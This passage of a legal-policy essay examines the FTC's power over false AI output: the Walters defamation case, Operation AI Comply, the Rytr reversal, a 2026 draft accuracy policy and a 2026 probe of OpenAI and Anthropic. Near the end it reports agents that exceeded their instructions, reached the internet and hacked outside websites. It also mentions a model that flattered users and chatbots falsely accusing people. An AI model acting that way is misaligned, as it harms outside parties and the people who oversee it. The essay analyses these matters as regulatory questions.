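A warning to Riehl could not protect Walters, so the unfairness test suits Walters's complaint better than the deception test. But his complaint would probably still fail it. The only person who had read the accusation did not believe it, and Walters conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. Under the FTC's 1980 letter, distress alone would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

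This does not settle the matter for ChatGPT as a whole, because the FTC can also consider likely injuries and small harms to many people. Tedone notes that it is hard to establish how many people have seen an AI-generated statement, because answers vary by user and perhaps only one person sees each of them. A private plaintiff may never find those readers. The FTC has a better chance of discovering whether there is a pattern, because it can demand a company's complaint records.

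It is less clear that someone who has never used ChatGPT counts as a "consumer". Walters is an imperfect example, since OpenAI told the court that he too had agreed to its terms of use, but having an account did not protect him from what ChatGPT told someone else. The FTC has sometimes read the word broadly, as in its case against the data broker Kochava, where it sought to protect people who were not the company's customers. But Kochava was selling true information, and applying the same reasoning to false statements would go further.

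Neither complaint provides the missing argument. CAIDP set out the conditions for unfairness but did not apply them to false statements about people. EPIC listed reputational damage, along with identity theft and deepfakes, as a result of OpenAI's collection of personal data, and treated false answers as a separate problem.

People in Walters's position could more easily show that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Walters had never seen the answer, so he could not check it as Riehl could by telephoning Gottlieb. EPIC adds that people without an OpenAI account could only ask the company to remove personal information from ChatGPT's output, and had to supply the prompts that produced it. They would therefore need to know what someone else had typed.

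The FTC would have the most difficulty with the requirement to weigh benefits. EPIC's claim that the benefits of OpenAI's products go only to its corporate clients and funders is implausible, since by its own figures about 180 million people were using ChatGPT. Jess Miers, a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that OpenAI could add more warnings but that the main alternative was "ripping the service off the market entirely". EPIC's complaint gives her view some support by citing the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who believed that large language models cannot work without hallucinating. If LeCun is right, the FTC could not demand a model that never errs. It would have to identify a safeguard that OpenAI could have adopted without losing much of the product's value.

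Cason's findings on fault are relevant even though unfairness does not require fault. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading", and Walters had no expert to say what more it should have done. The FTC could compel much better evidence. It might also question the comparison with the industry because, as Goldman points out, OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets its own standard.

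The FTC's strongest case would probably involve a false accusation that OpenAI failed to stop after the victim reported it. The law professor Eugene Volokh considers notice important in defamation too. Reason quotes his view that libel claims against AI companies are viable in principle, but that Walters did not appear to have told OpenAI about the falsehood and demanded that it stop. Blocking one known falsehood is far easier than eliminating all errors, although a crude filter on someone's name could also suppress true information.

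### Defamation law and the First Amendment

Khan had conceded at the hearing that the FTC does not directly address defamation. State law on a subject does not by itself keep the agency out, since states also have their own laws against fraud. A more serious objection is that defamation law protects speech in ways that the wording of Section 5 does not.

Cason found that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. She held that the company's efforts to prevent errors ruled this out. The Section 5 tests do not require malice or even carelessness. If the FTC could treat the same statement as an unfair practice, the government could act against an honest mistake about a public figure even though that person could not successfully sue. A court would probably require similar protections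 in an FTC case or reject the case altogether.

The Journal's comparison with newspapers is strongest against a case of this kind. Volokh makes the same comparison when he explains that OpenAI's general awareness of errors does not amount to malice, because a newspaper also knows that its writers sometimes get things wrong. But a reporter decides to make an accusation and an editor can check it before publication, while nobody at OpenAI decided to accuse Walters or read the answer before Riehl did. This difference could be a reason to give ChatGPT's answers less protection than journalism, or it could mean that no one acted with the state of mind that defamation law requires. OpenAI would also find the comparison awkward, because newspapers expect their readers to believe them and OpenAI told the Georgia court that ChatGPT produces "draft language" for users to verify.

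The comparison does not help OpenAI with the questions about its marketing. Freedom of the press would not protect a newspaper that lied to subscribers about its price, and the FTC could pursue the newspaper without judging its articles. Similarly, the FTC can ask whether OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's accuracy without deciding what anyone may say about Walters.

Cruz's constitutional argument was mainly about training data and disinformation, and he did not mention defamation. The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech on public questions, so he had good reason to warn the FTC against judging disinformation in general. False accusations against individuals have less protection. The law has long allowed people to sue over them, though such suits face limits that Walters failed to overcome.

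## What the FTC's later conduct shows about its reach over false AI output

More than three years after the demand leaked, no complaint, settlement or closing letter from the 2023 inquiry is publicly known. The inquiry may still be open, or the FTC may have closed it without an announcement, as it can with any investigation. EPIC had evidently seen no result by October 2024, when it asked the agency to investigate OpenAI.

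Requests for the FTC's records have not cleared this up. Heeter (2023), in *OpenAI Security Practices*, asked for complaints and investigation reports about the company and received a final response, but the FTC searched only for records up to 22 November 2023. Wayne (2025), in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, asked in March 2025 for the whole investigative file. The published correspondence includes an acknowledgement and an update but no records from the investigation. Wayne described the inquiry as one into "anticompetitive practices", which could have led FTC staff to the wrong file.

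The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially on 8 June 2026 for a public stock offering, and that its prospectus would need to mention an investigation by several states. OpenAI would probably also have to mention the FTC's 2023 inquiry if it is still open and matters to investors.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Donald Trump's administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. The review would cover the OpenAI inquiry if it was still open. The FTC has not announced how the review affected the inquiry.

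### Claims about what a product can do

The FTC has brought other AI cases since 2023. Most of its early AI work concerned allegedly deceptive claims about what AI can do, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. In September 2024, while Khan was still chair, the agency announced five cases in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith notes that three of them were about deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud.

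Another was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of its service. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chair in January 2025, supported the case, and the FTC finalized the order in February 2025.

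Under Ferguson the agency brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado to make such claims without evidence.

The Workado case resembles the dispute over ChatGPT because the detector's mistakes were false statements that could harm people who had never bought the product, such as a student whose essay it wrongly labelled as machine-written. But the FTC used the errors to show that the advertised accuracy figure was false, rather than treating each wrong label as a deception. It set out to protect the customers who had relied on that figure.

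The FTC could bring the same kind of case against OpenAI if it found a comparable promise. The company's 2023 claim about GPT-4's factual accuracy is harder to challenge because it only compared the model with its predecessor on internal tests, which the FTC would have to obtain.

### Rytr and the reversal of its order

The case against Rytr, also part of Operation AI Comply, came closer to making an AI system's output unlawful. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a "Testimonial & Review" feature that could turn a few words about a product into a detailed review, including information the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agency concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in large numbers.

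The agency charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive and, separately, with an unfair practice. Rytr settled by accepting an order that banned it from offering the service. Ferguson voted against the case.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. By then Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only active members of a commission that normally has five, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). In their view, the original complaint did not meet the FTC Act's requirements, and the order placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation, contrary to Trump's policy. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

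Two law firms drew somewhat different lessons from the reversal. Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), interprets it as a rejection of cases that rely mainly on speculation about what users will do later. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair.

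Parker Poe's reading would do little to protect OpenAI from a complaint like Mark Walters's. A Rytr review could mislead shoppers only after a user posted it, but ChatGPT gave its false accusation directly to a reader who had asked an honest question. Hogan Lovells' reading is a bigger obstacle for the FTC. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, so the agency would need better evidence of injury than his case provided.

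No court reviewed the Rytr theory. The original order was a settlement, and two commissioners, one of whom had opposed the case from the start, later reversed it. A future commission could return to Khan's approach.

### The draft policy on accuracy

An executive order of 11 December 2025 led the FTC to address false output more directly. Trump, who wanted to limit state AI laws, gave the agency 90 days to issue a policy statement on how its power over deception applies to AI models. According to Moriarty (2026), the statement had to explain when that power overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC released a draft for public comment, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the order.

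The draft distinguishes between errors a developer cannot prevent and changes it makes on purpose. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the FTC does not believe hallucinations "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5. Misrepresenting how likely they are could still be deceptive. This is close to the distinction Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress made in 2023, and hard to reconcile with CAIDP's view that false outputs are themselves deception.

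Under the draft, ChatGPT's accusation against Walters would not by itself violate the deception rule. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI had misled customers about how often such errors occur. The draft covers only deception, so it does not settle whether the same accusation could be an unfair practice.

The FTC treats deliberate changes to AI output differently. It argues that AI companies market their systems as trying to give the best answer they can, and that a company misleads its customers if it secretly steers answers toward another goal. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes the draft's example of a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. The FTC also criticises Colorado's AI law, which it believes could push companies to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. It says that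 companies could not use compliance with such a law as a defence.

Steptoe, another law firm, calls this a significant new theory because it extends deception beyond what a company says about its product to how it designs and optimises a model. Senator Ted Cruz opposed FTC scrutiny of product design in 2023. Two Republican commissioners have now proposed to examine design, though for a different purpose.

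A reasonable argument supports the draft. A customer who asks a factual question expects the developer to be trying to answer it, and cannot see a hidden instruction to do something else. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a company could still pursue other goals as long as it told users clearly and conspicuously. A deliberate choice is also easier to avoid than a hallucination, so the FTC would not be requiring a model that never makes mistakes.

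This is difficult because someone has to decide which answer was accurate before the developer changed it. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They point out that the agency never policed such claims by encyclopedias, which made grander promises than AI companies do. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a petition about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news.

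Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC can sometimes act against false advertising for a publication. In a 1967 case against Rodale Press, which sold a health encyclopedia, the agency said it was challenging the advertisements, not the truth of the book. It found that the advertisements promised readers they would be able to prevent most diseases. In a later case against Agora Financial, a court refused to hold a book about diabetes to the standard for medical products, but found two misrepresentations in the advertising.

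These cases give more support to a claim against OpenAI for exaggerating ChatGPT's accuracy than to one based on ChatGPT's answers. The comparison with books is imperfect because a book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot produces new text for each request. But ChatGPT's answers are still mostly speech about the world rather than advertisements for OpenAI, and the First Amendment protects such speech more than advertising.

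The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a model that OpenAI changed because it flattered users too much. OpenAI thought customers found the flattery unsettling and trusted the model less. Cato calls this change a subjective editorial decision. Any developer makes many such decisions during training, and it is not obvious which ones the FTC would count as steering a model away from what users expect.

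Frankfurt Kurnit reports that, under the draft, a company could not rely on a disclaimer buried in its terms of service or on a single notice that later disappears into fine print. The more an answer departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the draft cites a finding that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Georgia ruling against Walters, in which the judge thought an experienced user would check.

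The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that the FTC could show deception, because the major AI companies do not promise perfect accuracy. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". This is a fair answer to a complaint about hallucinations but a weaker one to a complaint about steering, since a warning that a model makes mistakes does not disclose that the developer has altered its answers on purpose.

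ICLE also considers the unfairness test, which the draft leaves aside. It argues that a claim based on inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving the Medal of Honor, and a plurality rejected any general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. ICLE concludes that an unfairness claim would need to involve a recognised category of unprotected speech. Defamation is one of those categories, so ICLE's argument is weaker against a case about false accusations than against a general campaign for accuracy. In such a case, the FTC would presumably face the same limits as defamation plaintiffs, including the rule on public figures that helped defeat Walters.

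EPIC (2026) opposed the draft, although it might have been expected to welcome wider FTC action on false output. It told the agency that it was false to suggest companies violate Section 5 by complying with state AI laws. EPIC had good reason to care, because state laws offer another way to regulate the companies it has complained about.

The draft is also a poor guide to how the FTC will interpret Section 5 in the long run. It is a proposal that creates no new legal obligations, and the two commissioners who approved it are Republicans acting on an executive order. Frankfurt Kurnit expects commissioners whom the president can remove at will to follow his priorities more closely. In 2023 the Republican congressman Dan Bishop worried that a bare majority of commissioners could decide what is unfair, and three years later two commissioners were able to propose a new account of what is deceptive.

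### The 2026 investigation

In September 2025, while it was revising its policy on AI, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It issued the orders for a study, under a separate power to collect information, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded human instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic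 over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said each demand was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. The demands asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to comment further, so the details come only from Curi's source.

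OpenAI responded that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Altman had made a similar promise to cooperate in 2023, but had also complained about a leak, which OpenAI did not do this time. The FTC itself had confirmed the later investigation.

The legal basis is largely the same as in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising ABC News, describes an inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Both investigations also cover privacy and the companies' public statements, but the main subject has changed from what a chatbot writes to what AI systems do and how well their developers control them. The published accounts do not mention reputational harm, which the FTC named in 2023, though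 a short summary of a 50-page document could easily omit it.

In 2023, Republicans complained that the FTC's demands under a Democratic chair were vague and costly. In 2026, a Republican chair sent longer demands to two companies at once, less than a year after setting aside the Rytr order as a burden on innovation. Curi reports that Ferguson has said unsafe AI systems should not be released. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the investigation became public a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The administration was therefore seeking voluntary commitments while also compelling companies to answer questions.

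The incidents also weaken Cruz's distinction between use and design, because an agent that hacks a website against its instructions is not simply doing what a user wants. The FTC could ask whether the agent's developer had adequate safeguards.

In such a case, the owner of a hacked website may not count as a consumer of the AI product, which is also a difficulty for a complaint like Walters's. If a court decided that the owner did count, people falsely accused by chatbots could cite the decision. They would still have to overcome the First Amendment, which is a much smaller obstacle in a case about hacking.
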